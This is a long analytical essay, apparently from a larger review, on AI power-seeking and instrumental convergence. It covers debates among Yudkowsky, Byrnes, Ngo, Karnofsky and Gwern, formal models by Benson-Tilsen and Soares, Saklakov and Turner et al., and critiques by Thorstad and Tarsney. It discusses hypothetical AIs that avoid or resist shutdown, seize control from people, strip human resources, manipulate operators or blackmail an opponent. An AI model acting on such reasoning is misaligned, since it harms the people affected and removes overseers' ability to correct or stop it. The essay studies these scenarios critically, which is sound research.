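In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's description of the single goal a clear strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that people talk about an AI that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to explain. An AI that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would give exactly the same results, because it would add up the value of everything it wants and choose the action with the highest expected total.

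Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals isn't what matters. In the example of the 35-point gap, a planner with a hundred goals would still choose the unrestricted plan if none of them gave it a reason to avoid the harm, but a single goal that weighed strongly enough against the harm would change its choice. Amodei's claim that models pick up humanlike motivations is partly about what their goals are, so Yudkowsky's point about how many they have doesn't rebut it.

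A commenter on the copy of *On The Adolescence of Technology* at LessWrong, a discussion site, defended Amodei against the charge of making a strawman argument. The commenter argued that if an AI wants many things, and the value it gets from more of each falls at different rates, it will end up turning almost everything into whichever thing keeps its value longest. It will then look as if it has a single narrow goal, much as Amodei described. But the commenter thought Amodei was wrong to call this a hidden assumption, because it is the conclusion of a careful argument. That argument still assumes an AI that maximises total value, which is the other half of what Amodei was questioning.

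Mowshowitz also denies that an AI has to choose actions purely by their results in order to seek power. He writes that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, and that an AI that followed rules or tried to be virtuous would also conclude that becoming more powerful was good. It is plausible that power would help such an AI, but he accepts that a rule-following AI might seek power only within its rules, and those rules could exclude seizing things or killing people.

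He also predicts that AIs will lose this psychological complexity as they become more capable, until they act more or less optimally. He says the same thing happens when people become very good at an activity. But getting better at an activity doesn't by itself widen the range of actions a person is willing to consider. Someone can become an extremely strong chess player without becoming any more willing to drug an opponent.

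### Searching for a plan or imitating people

The same LessWrong commenter recommended a different answer to Amodei, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026). Byrnes starts from the fact that an AI choosing actions at random would almost never found a successful company or invent a new branch of science. If an AI does these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and he thinks only two explanations work in practice.

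One kind of planner searches for actions that bring about certain results. Planning algorithms work this way, and so do systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a system for actions that turn out well. Byrnes argues that such systems are ruthless by default, because they will use any available means to get a high score. For example, a system whose objective is to make a person happy may find that forcibly drugging them gets the best score. A system penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught.

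The other explanation is imitation. Developers can train an AI to predict what a skilled human would do, and then have it act on those predictions. Byrnes believes today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way. He doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default, because the people they imitate aren't.

These two methods would produce different answers to the question about the gas. A search that selects plans only by their results does not avoid dangerous ones, so it is likely to choose a dangerous plan if such plans are more common or more reliable than safe ones. Imitation favours the kinds of plans that people make, which may be very rare among all the plans that would work. Byrnes's argument therefore supports Turner's conjecture for planners that search, and explains why current language models might be an exception.

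Byrnes doesn't expect the exception to last. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so developers will eventually turn to systems that search for results, either by changing language models or by replacing them. To illustrate, he imagines putting millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He claims that this decision would have to depend on results, and that the influence of the original human writing would gradually fade.

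A commenter objected that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning to train language models, so Byrnes should be less sure that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The commenter added that humans in the box would choose ideas by their results without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. An AI might learn the whole human process of invention by imitation, including the restraint. Still, the commenter thought that developers who tried to build such a system would probably make a ruthless one by accident.

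Byrnes replied with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe as he is before and after that month, but Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the way Joe changes during the month well enough to learn an unfamiliar subject the same way. If Byrnes is wrong, an AI could go well beyond existing human knowledge and still prefer the kinds of plans that people would make.

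## Systems that produce plans without acting

A planner does not need a mind. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines one without any, which he calls the *outcome pump*. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads causes a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, a fair coin will end up tails 99 times in 100. In general, an outcome with an ordinary probability p and a reset probability r ends up with a weight of

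p × (1 − r),

and the weights set the odds of what the user sees happen. Nothing inside the device wants tails.

### The burning building

In Yudkowsky's story, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building with your elderly mother trapped inside. The pump doesn't understand English, so you pick her out with a photograph and set it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. Yudkowsky then supposes that you had ruled out explosions by requiring that the building materials not spread over a large volume. This time she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

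The harm has two sources. The wish specified distance but not survival, so a dead mother far away scored better than a living one on the pavement. The search also covered every physically possible future, including ones no rescuer would think of. A neighbour who heard the same badly worded request would look for a ladder. The same search would have saved your mother if the wish had included everything you cared about, but Yudkowsky thinks such a wish would have to contain all of human morality.

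The outcome also depends on how sharply the chance of a reset falls with distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firefighters would bring her out one time in a hundred and that the gas main would explode one time in a million. The two outcomes become equally likely only if the explosion is 10,000 times as likely as the rescue to escape a reset. In Yudkowsky's example of a machine that spits out money, $100 is ten times as likely to escape a reset as $10. If distance worked the same way and the explosion threw her five times as far as the firefighters carried her, the rescue would still be 2,000 times as likely. A wish for her to be 100 metres away within five seconds would be much more dangerous, because no firefighter could manage that. The story works only if ordinary rescues satisfy the wish badly or not at all.

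The pump also has a regret button. Every wish automatically makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, which is meant to rule out results that would upset the user. In the story, a burning beam falls on the user as they reach for the button. This is the closest the example comes to a convergent instrumental strategy, since the beam removes a threat to the outcome even though the pump has no survival instinct. The explosion, by contrast, would help with very few goals. The button does offer some protection. If the explosion had a one in a million chance of happening, and only one explosion in a thousand came with an accident that kept the user from pressing the button, the probability of both would be one in a billion. The probability of a rescue by firefighters would stay the same. A wish that rewarded distance steeply enough could still outweigh that difference.

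In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information human values contain, and so about how much developers would have to get a system to want. He denies that it was ever meant to show that a superintelligence couldn't understand those values. So a chatbot that knows what "get my mother out" means is not a counterexample.

The pump has no mind, but its reset rule would count as psychology under Turner's very broad definition. Unlike a system that only writes plans, the pump also changes the world as soon as the user presses Enter.

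### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such a system in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. The passage, later reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, begins with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a *tool AI*.

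Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's argument about tool AIs at length. In this argument, tools and agents both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely results and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculation from execution in nearly all existing software and should be able to do so in a much more capable AI. This literature often presents an *oracle AI*, which only answers questions, as a dangerous agent that its builders have locked in a box. Karnofsky thought a tool would need no box because it has no motivations. He saw no reason to expect its description of an action to be deceptive, because the tool is not trying to maximise anything by writing it.

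In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) similarly complains that researchers have usually assumed a superintelligence would be a rational agent pursuing its own goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

Harm could still come from what the plan contains, from a reader's failure to spot a problem, or from the planner's influence on the reader.

A dangerous plan is still dangerous when the system that produces it only writes it down. If one step in a plan for curing a disease releases something lethal, that step will be just as lethal when a person carries it out. The system doesn't have to be an agent to produce such a plan, since a random draw from the successful plans could produce the same text. But a written plan does nothing until somebody acts on it, so a competent reader can be a real safeguard.

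How well reading a plan before carrying it out works as a safeguard depends on whether the reader can recognise the danger. *Tools versus agents*, a 2012 response to Karnofsky, describes a tool that has to prevent human suffering and offers two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any reader could choose between these. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) gives harder examples. If Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, you can't tell by reading it whether the protein will fold into the right shape. A laboratory could make the protein and check, but finding out what it does to patients over ten years would take ten years.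 This problem doesn't require an agent either, since an honest system with no aims can make a mistake that nobody is able to see.

Checking also works less well when most of the plans are dangerous. Suppose a reader approves every safe plan and catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 1 per cent of the approved plans will be dangerous if half of all the plans are, and about 91 per cent will be if 999 in every thousand are. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth, makes a similar point about asking an oracle for a cure for cancer. In Raemon's version, Wentworth expects most plans that work to involve acquiring resources in ways that conflict with human values, so the reader would have to go through a great many to find a good one. He says people instead imagine getting a hundred plans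 of which perhaps half are reasonable. How hard the reader's task is therefore depends on the same unknown proportions as Bensinger's lottery.

Rewarding the system for plans that people can understand leads to other problems, according to *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will die soon whatever anyone does. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The system could give this answer without malice, just by choosing its report based on what will happen after the patient reads it.

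Karnofsky's design avoids this problem if it works exactly as he describes. The system would score each action as if somebody had carried it out, then describe the highest-scoring one by a fixed rule, regardless of the description's effect. But when the plan is too long to read, somebody has to decide what the description leaves out. Yudkowsky thinks a more formal version of "explain this to the user" would be something like choosing the explanation that best brings the user's beliefs into line with reality. That rule chooses text by its effect on a person. The effect is benign if the designers specify it correctly, but since they would have to specify it, separating the scoring from the description is no longer enough to avoid the problem.

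Of these three ways for harm to happen, only systematic influence on the reader needs something like an agent, in Bensinger's thin sense, because the system has to choose its words for their results. Such influence would also make the reader's 99 per cent success rate misleading. If developers train a system to get its plans approved, the dangerous plans it learns to write will tend to be among the 1 per cent that the reader misses.

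### A planner for imaginary situations

In *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the transcript of an online discussion, Ngo asked about a system that could make much better plans than any human but only wrote them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what would make this safe. He saw no obvious difference between a superintelligence sending the DNA sequence for a nanomachine it had designed straight to a laboratory and a person retyping that sequence into an email. This objection is fair if the person only retypes, but weaker if they can check the design or refuse to send anything they don't understand.

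Ngo then suggested a planner for hypothetical situations. It receives a goal and a description of a situation, and writes a plan that would reach the goal if the situation were real. Ngo thought that writing plans that would achieve something differed from trying to achieve something in the real world.

Yudkowsky accepted that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that training would reliably produce it. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it didn't produce people who care only about how many descendants they have. Similarly, training on imaginary problems might not produce a system that cares only about imaginary problems. Even if the training worked, a text that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. Anyone could also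 type in a description of the real world, and the planner would then plan for the real world without any internal changes.

The last of these shows that the safeguard depends on the choice of inputs, and so on the people who choose them. It also creates a dilemma for users. They can apply a plan for an imaginary situation only to the extent that the situation resembles their own, but the closer the resemblance, the less the imaginary setting protects them.

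Nate Soares, who was moderating, expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system. He meant that a planner so close to being an agent would probably share many of an agent's other dangers.

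Ngo next suggested limiting the output to a short outline. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He said he could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but it would be useless. He argued that a system must have understood many complicated things to find an outline that people could follow but could never have thought of. That seems right, but it shows only that the system is capable, which was not in dispute. A short outline still leaves less room for a harmful detail that nobody notices, and people who fill in the rest themselves will know what they have added.

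Ngo also asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators. The fraction would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. Whether it finishes depends on the total amount of thinking as well as the fraction. One per cent of an hour is 36 seconds, but 1 per cent of a million hours is 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work for one person. Ngo's proposal is therefore more promising for small jobs than for the superhuman ones Yudkowsky had in mind.

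Much of this stemmed from a disagreement about whether abilities come separately. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. He said this might be possible in principle, but the first good driver that training finds will probably be able to drive both. He thought an AI able to design nanomachines would, by default, be close to one that could understand and manipulate people. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward a nanoengineer would get from modelling humans rather than from becoming better at nanoengineering. Yudkowsky replied that our ancestors got a reproductive benefit from chipping stone tools and outwitting one another, and that the abilities this gave them later turned out to be enough for nuclear power, even though nuclear power stations had given them no such benefit.

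Yudkowsky conceded that it would plausibly be much easier to build a system that was superhuman at proving theorems without being an agent, if it only had to produce proofs that a computer could check. Such a proof avoids all three dangers of a written plan, because it contains no steps for people to carry out, a program can verify every line, and the system gains nothing by persuading anyone. But Yudkowsky knew of no theorem whose proof would stop other people from building a lethal AI. He said science is harder to make safe in this way because it involves modelling the real world and often planning experiments in it.

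### Agents as the central worry

In 2023, Ngo bluntly accused Bensinger of calling the core worry, agents that try to achieve goals, a misconception. He also thought Bensinger's framing was a poor way to teach the basics. Ngo had tried to convey all his own subtler thoughts about agency in an introductory class, and it had gone badly.

A commenter defended Bensinger by arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of the space of problems, not of agents. The commenter said people misunderstand this so often, and draw so many other conclusions from the misunderstanding, that Bensinger was right to correct it at the start. This defense answers the complaint about teaching better than the complaint about what to fear, because even if most solutions to a problem are dangerous, a solution that nobody has found or carried out is harmless.

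In his reply to Raemon, Ngo had already raised a difficulty for the claim about problems. He took the argument about the oracle and replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure every time, yet it clearly fails for chess, and he was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. The tasks must therefore differ in some way that the argument leaves out.

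One commenter suggested that a task is safe if it is easy or isolated from the real world. Chess is both, the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, and founding a company is neither. Another commenter thought that even chess might not be safe. A system looking for the plan most likely to win could tell its user to ask the opposing grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that the user knew about his affair, and would try to lose.

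Ngo agreed that more agent-like systems would do better at such tasks, but denied that a system had to be agent-like to do very well. Training for very good performance therefore needn't produce a system that resorts to blackmail. This fits the history of chess programs, which became far better than any human while choosing only chess moves. Ngo was interested in whether the first system able to do some useful piece of science might be much better at science than at taking over the world. Bensinger's claim about the space of plans can't settle this, because the answer depends on which systems developers build first.

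### From advice to action

Even if a tool is safer than an agent, people may turn it into an agent. Gwern argues that agents will usually replace tools because human approval is slow. If a person accounts for half of the delay in each of a trading program's decisions, making the program infinitely fast only doubles the speed of each decision. Gwern also cites advanced chess, in which human players work with programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

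Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave as a tool by only communicating. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when its actions don't help. The argument also doesn't establish whether the advantage is large or negligible. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may persuade people to keep the slower tool, but he expects constant pressure to switch to agents.

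The distinction between producing plans and acting can become small even when the software doesn't change. Large numbers of drivers follow Google Maps' directions, so its advice changes the traffic it predicts. Gwern notes that people regularly blame such programs for making congestion worse.

A language model's advice is especially easy to turn into action, because the model produces text and a few lines of ordinary code can pass that text to a computer as commands. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. The training goals that Amodei listed in 2026 included writing an app, and a model with the tools for that job can run its code, read the error messages and try again before anyone has looked at the first version. Such a product already includes Yudkowsky's one line of shell command. The operator can require a person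 to read and approve each command, but this brings back the delay that made the advice-only tool unattractive.

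## An agent indifferent to the region where people live

Suppose an agent can act without anyone's approval and doesn't care what happens in the places where people live. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to find out when such an agent would leave people alone. In their model, the agent has no wish to hurt anyone, but it usually has a reason to take what it can from those places, because the resources are useful somewhere it does care about.

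Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will think the theorems trivial, and the proofs are short. But a proof must state all its assumptions, so we can change them one at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Regions, resources and a final score

The model divides the universe into n separate regions. Region i is in some state s_i, and at each step the agent takes an action a_i there. A fixed rule, T_i(a_i, s_i), determines the region's next state from only that action and the region's current state, so events in one region never directly change another.

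The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can divide among the regions or leave idle. Some actions are possible only with particular resources. A second rule, T^R_i(R_i, a_i, s_i), specifies the resources the agent gets from region i after sending the set R_i there and taking action a_i. Resources, which can be matter, energy, machines or techniques, are the only link between regions.

When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

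U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n).

The agent then follows the strategy, meaning a full list of actions and allocations, with the highest total. Leftover resources and events along the way don't count toward that total.

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. In symbols, U_i(s) = U_i(s′) for any two states s and s′ of that region.

A *null action* brings in no new resources. The agent gets back at most what it sent, so T^R_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) ⊆ R_i, where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Painting a fence is a null action because it uses up paint and yields no new resources, although the fence may look better. An action that brings in anything new is *non-null*.

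A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that always returns what the agent put in and at least once returns something extra. That is, T^R_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) ⊇ R_i at every step, and at some step the left side contains something that R_i does not. For example, someone who props an idle ladder against an apple tree comes home with the ladder and some apples. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs nothing from outside the region, like picking up fallen apples by hand. This means P^t = ∅ (the empty set) at every step t, where P^t is what the agent supplies from outside. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy for the other regions if it uses only resources that the strategy leaves idle. The ladder trip is compatible with the day's other work if nobody else needs the ladder.

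### When taking something becomes the best plan

Lemma 1 starts from a strategy b that takes only null actions in region i, and supposes that a compatible cheap lunch is available there. The agent can add the lunch without changing anything it does elsewhere, because the lunch uses only idle resources and returns them at every step. The other regions therefore end up exactly as before. Region i may end up completely different, but an indifferent agent gives all its states the same score. If c is the combined strategy, then

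U(c) = U(b).

Theorem 1 shows that if one of the agent's best strategies leaves region i alone, adding the lunch to it produces another strategy that is just as good. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if one exists, this result holds whatever the agent values in other regions.

At this point in the argument, taking the region's resources and leaving them are equally good strategies, because an agent that already has everything it can use gains nothing by taking more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify how the agent chooses between equally good strategies. Leaving people alone wouldn't make it any worse at achieving its goals, so even a very slight preference for doing so would protect them.

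Theorem 2 gives the conditions that rule out a tie. Let u be the best score the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for some strategy b that scores more than u in those regions. Then every optimal strategy for an indifferent agent includes a non-null action in region i, since any strategy without one scores at most u elsewhere.

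Theorem 3 allows the agent to care about region i up to a point. Let Δu_i be the difference between the highest and lowest scores it could give that region. The conclusion still holds if

U(b) > u + Δu_i,

because the gain elsewhere is then larger than anything the agent could lose in region i.

Suppose an agent has one unit of resource, and each unit it spends in the region it values is worth one point. If it first uses the unit to strip a region it is indifferent to, it gets three units back and can score three points instead of one. Now suppose it also values leaving the other region intact at v points. Leaving that region alone scores 1 + v and stripping it scores 3, so the agent strips it if v is less than 2, leaves it alone if v is more than 2, and scores the same either way if v is exactly 2.

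The threshold depends on how many extra units the agent can use. If the valued region can use only two units, stripping the other region gains one point, so any v above one protects it. If the valued region can use only one unit, any positive v is enough. Having more resources elsewhere doesn't lower the threshold by itself, because an agent that starts with a hundred units and could use more still gains two points from the same investment.

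An indifferent agent therefore has a reason to touch a region unless collecting the resources there would use up at least as much as it gained, or more resources would be useless to it elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that to be sure the agent will take nothing, we would at least have to confirm that no possible series of actions in the region is a "cheap lunch" compatible with an optimal strategy.

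But an agent can take something without taking everything. A non-null action is any action that brings in something new, so buying a sack of apples at the market price would count. The philosopher Thorstad makes this one of his main objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He accepts that a very capable agent will probably move some resources out of the region where people live, since most decision-makers sometimes move resources from one place to another and often should. But a catastrophe requires the agent to take so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future, and Theorems 2 and 3 don't establish that it would.

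### Burning the region for energy

In the paper's worked example, the agent strips the region almost completely. Each region in this toy universe contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. Burning is a free lunch because it takes no energy. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its score for a region is the number of 1s there multiplied by a weight, w_i.

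People live in region h, and the agent gives that region a weight of zero and every other region a positive weight. If the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in region h, or all but one. Suppose there is only one other region, both regions have four bits, and the other region's bits are all 0. The agent can leave region h alone, burn two of the other region's bits, and use the energy to turn the remaining two into 1s. If it instead burns all four bits in region h, it can turn all four of the other region's bits into 1s. In general, if two bits in region h were still unburned, the agent could use them to gain another 1 somewhere else.

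Thorstad finds this plausible but not especially new. For example, he writes that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He thinks proponents need to show that agents that do care about people would also be dangerous.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider an agent that gives region h a positive weight. This agent doesn't leave the region alone either. When it has finished, region h contains at most one 0, because the agent has burned the other bits or set them to 1. Even if the people there want their bits to read 0101, an agent that gives the region a very high weight will turn them into 1111, given enough energy.

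Thorstad replies that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make w_h large. The agent would then bring resources into the region where people live. He is right that the model gives no reason to expect a low weight. But a higher weight would produce more 1s in that region, and the people there didn't ask for 1s. The designers would also have to change what the agent scores, so the example supports worrying about a wrongly specified goal as much as about indifference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the goal to be wrong because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad answers, fairly, that this claim may be important but goes beyond their theorems.

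### Trading, seizing and the cost of a fight

Waser and Hall had argued that powerful machines would behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal too. In the model, an indifferent agent trades with people when that is the easiest way to get their resources, and seizes the resources when that yields more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect trade as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A machine that could get far more by rearranging the region, for instance by covering the land with robotic laboratories that nobody could remove, would do so with little regard for whether people could still live there.

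Suppose that trading brings the agent one extra unit of resources and seizing brings it two, so the agent seizes. If people fought back and destroyed one and a half units, seizing would bring in only half a unit, and the agent would trade.

The theorems don't cover a fight of this kind, because a cheap lunch must return everything the agent puts in. Read strictly, this requirement excludes most real ways of getting resources. A copper mine burns diesel and doesn't give it back, however profitable the copper is. Even the paper's own example, solar panels that later repay the energy used to make them, breaks the rule that every step must return what it used. The panels are easy to accommodate if nothing else needs the energy before they repay it. For the mine and the fight, we have to compare what the whole plan uses up with what it gains, and the answer depends on the amounts involved.

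*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a general form of this restriction. If Π_1 is a set of available strategies and Π_2 contains all of Π_1 and perhaps more, the best strategy in Π_2 is at least as good as the best in Π_1. This assumes that the old strategies remain available and are worth as much as before. Acquiring resources can take time, change the environment or provoke a response, and any of these can make the old strategies worth less.

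A separate model with an explicit cost of conflict comes from Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. His agent earns a reward r at each step but faces a probability p, also at each step, that people will shut it down. It can remove this risk for good by seizing control, at a one-time cost C. A reward that arrives one step later is worth only γ times as much to the agent, where γ is less than 1. Seizing control immediately is worth

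γr / (1 − γ) − C,

and never seizing it is worth

r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, these come to 99r − C and about 50.3r, so the agent seizes control if C is less than the reward from about 49 steps. If γ is 0.9, they come to 9r − C and about 9.2r, so the agent wouldn't seize control even if C were zero. Saklakov assumes that an attempt to seize control always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the agent with γ of 0.99 would need slightly better than even odds of success before it tried, even if C were zero.

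People can also deter an agent from taking their resources by punishing theft. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc that people own. It does best by stealing the zinc without being punished, next best by buying it, and worst by stealing it and being punished. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects people to punish theft. They have a reason to do so only if punishing the theft leaves them better off than tolerating it.

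Thompson, an economist, then considers what happens as people lose their protections. If they can't punish the superintelligence but can move to a rival's territory, it limits what it takes so that they don't leave. If there is no rival, a sufficiently patient superintelligence still takes only part of what they produce, because taking more now would leave less to take later. He concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape. But all these protections except punishment depend on people producing something that the superintelligence couldn't get with fewer resources without them. If it could produce more by clearing them away and using the land and energy itself, patience would give it more reason to do so.

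### A score that counts only the end

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent might also leave people productive for a while, since what it gets from a region can depend on the region's condition. But the agent acts for only a finite number of steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region yields one unit per step while in working order, or five units all at once if the agent strips it. With ten steps to go, stripping it immediately yields five units and never stripping it yields ten. The best plan is to collect one unit per step for nine steps and strip the region on the tenth, for a total of 14. If there were no last step, and each step of delay reduced a unit's value by less than 20 per cent, never stripping the region would be best.

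If only the final state is scored, an agent that values a region also has less reason to preserve it before then. If the damage is reversible, the agent can dismantle the region, use what it finds, and restore everything just before it stops, without losing any points. The people living there would probably be harmed in the meantime, but the score would not count that harm.

The model also assumes that the regions are independent. Smoke from a factory in one region can't drift into the next. People in region h can destroy what the agent sends there and deny it what it hoped to take, but they can't attack anything outside the region. The agent also acts in every region at every step, so attacking region h doesn't distract it from other work. These assumptions make seizing things look less harmful to the agent than it would often be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has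 no such boundaries between regions.

### What the agent knows and how it chooses

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the agent must be "more or less omniscient" to choose the best of all possible strategies. They accept that the model may be of little use for predicting which strategies a realistic program would find. They are still confident that a powerful enough system that roughly maximised its score would strip a region if it could work out how. In the invented example, suppose the investment comes back with two more units only half the time and is otherwise lost. Investing is then worth one and a half points on average, compared with one point for leaving the region alone. An agent that maximises its average score and is indifferent to the region still invests, but valuing the region's preservation at half a point would now make the two options equal. An agent that dislikes risk might keep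 its one unit even if it didn't care about the region at all.

The exact maximiser is also only one kind of planner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that developers can avoid the danger by not building powerful agents that maximise a score, or by choosing a score that gives the agent the right reasons to change the region where people live. *New paper* (2015), the announcement of this work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), similarly suggests designing agents that violate the theorems' assumptions.

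Thorstad thinks some simple designs might be enough. In one, the agent estimates the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiplies the act's value by that probability or by its square. Suppose the estimate is 50 per cent for stripping the region and 100 per cent for leaving it alone. Stripping then scores 1.5 instead of three, which is still better than the one point for leaving the region alone. With the square, stripping scores 0.75, so the agent leaves the region alone. This works only if the agent's estimates are honest and accurate, and a larger gain from stripping would need a heavier penalty. If stripping brought in ten units, it would score 2.5 even with the square, and the agent would strip the region.

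Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that having a use for money wouldn't make him rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. In Theorem 3's terms, he has a very large Δu_i, like the person who treasures an oak too much to cut it down. The theorem doesn't establish whether an AI system will have such a large Δu_i.

The agent in the model isn't located in any region, so nobody can unplug it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that one could add a kind of death to the model, for example by making the agent lose all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such additions "somewhat ad hoc". Their theorems are therefore about gathering resources and don't show that the agent would remove threats, although they also predict in the paper's conclusion that powerful AI systems will tend to preserve themselves.

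The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says the model makes substantial assumptions, including its separate regions and its rules for producing and allocating resources. He writes that results depending on such assumptions give "only limited support" to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of goals and situations. Tarsney, who has a more general model of his own, still thinks there is something importantly right about the claim.

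His criticism applies to the agent's goals as well as its surroundings. Because the score is a sum over regions, the model can't represent an agent that wants two regions to match or wants people in different regions to be equally well off. Complete indifference to a region is also a very special goal, since it requires giving every possible state of that region exactly the same score. Theorem 3 covers agents with some concern for the region, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't work out what share of possible goals falls below its threshold, so their claim that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources relies on a guess about that share.

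## Random goals and the choice to keep options open

We can count what "most" goals favor, rather than guess, by fixing a small environment, going through the ways of assigning value to its states, and working out the best first move for each. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about such counts in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked whether an agent would keep its options open and, in particular, avoid shutdown.

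Their main example has eight states. From the starting point, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't come back from any of these. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of the two indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one of them, because the other always sends it straight back.

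### How to measure power

A *reward function*, R, gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. *Discounting* works as in Saklakov's model, so a reward t steps from now is worth γ^t times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount rate. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 0.5 per cent of its value if γ is 0.9, and about 60 per cent if γ is 0.99. An agent with a low γ therefore has little reason to work towards anything as distant as whole-brain emulation.

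An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total. Call that total V*_R(s, γ) for an agent starting in state s. Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they average the total over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

E_R stands for the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite no matter how patient the agent is.

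Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so each of those states has a power of 2/3. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a power of about 0.59 if γ is 0.9. This is lower than 2/3 because when the other state has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every second step.

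These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If every agent were rewarded only for shutdown, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a definition of "most" that didn't depend on any one distribution.

### What "most" counts

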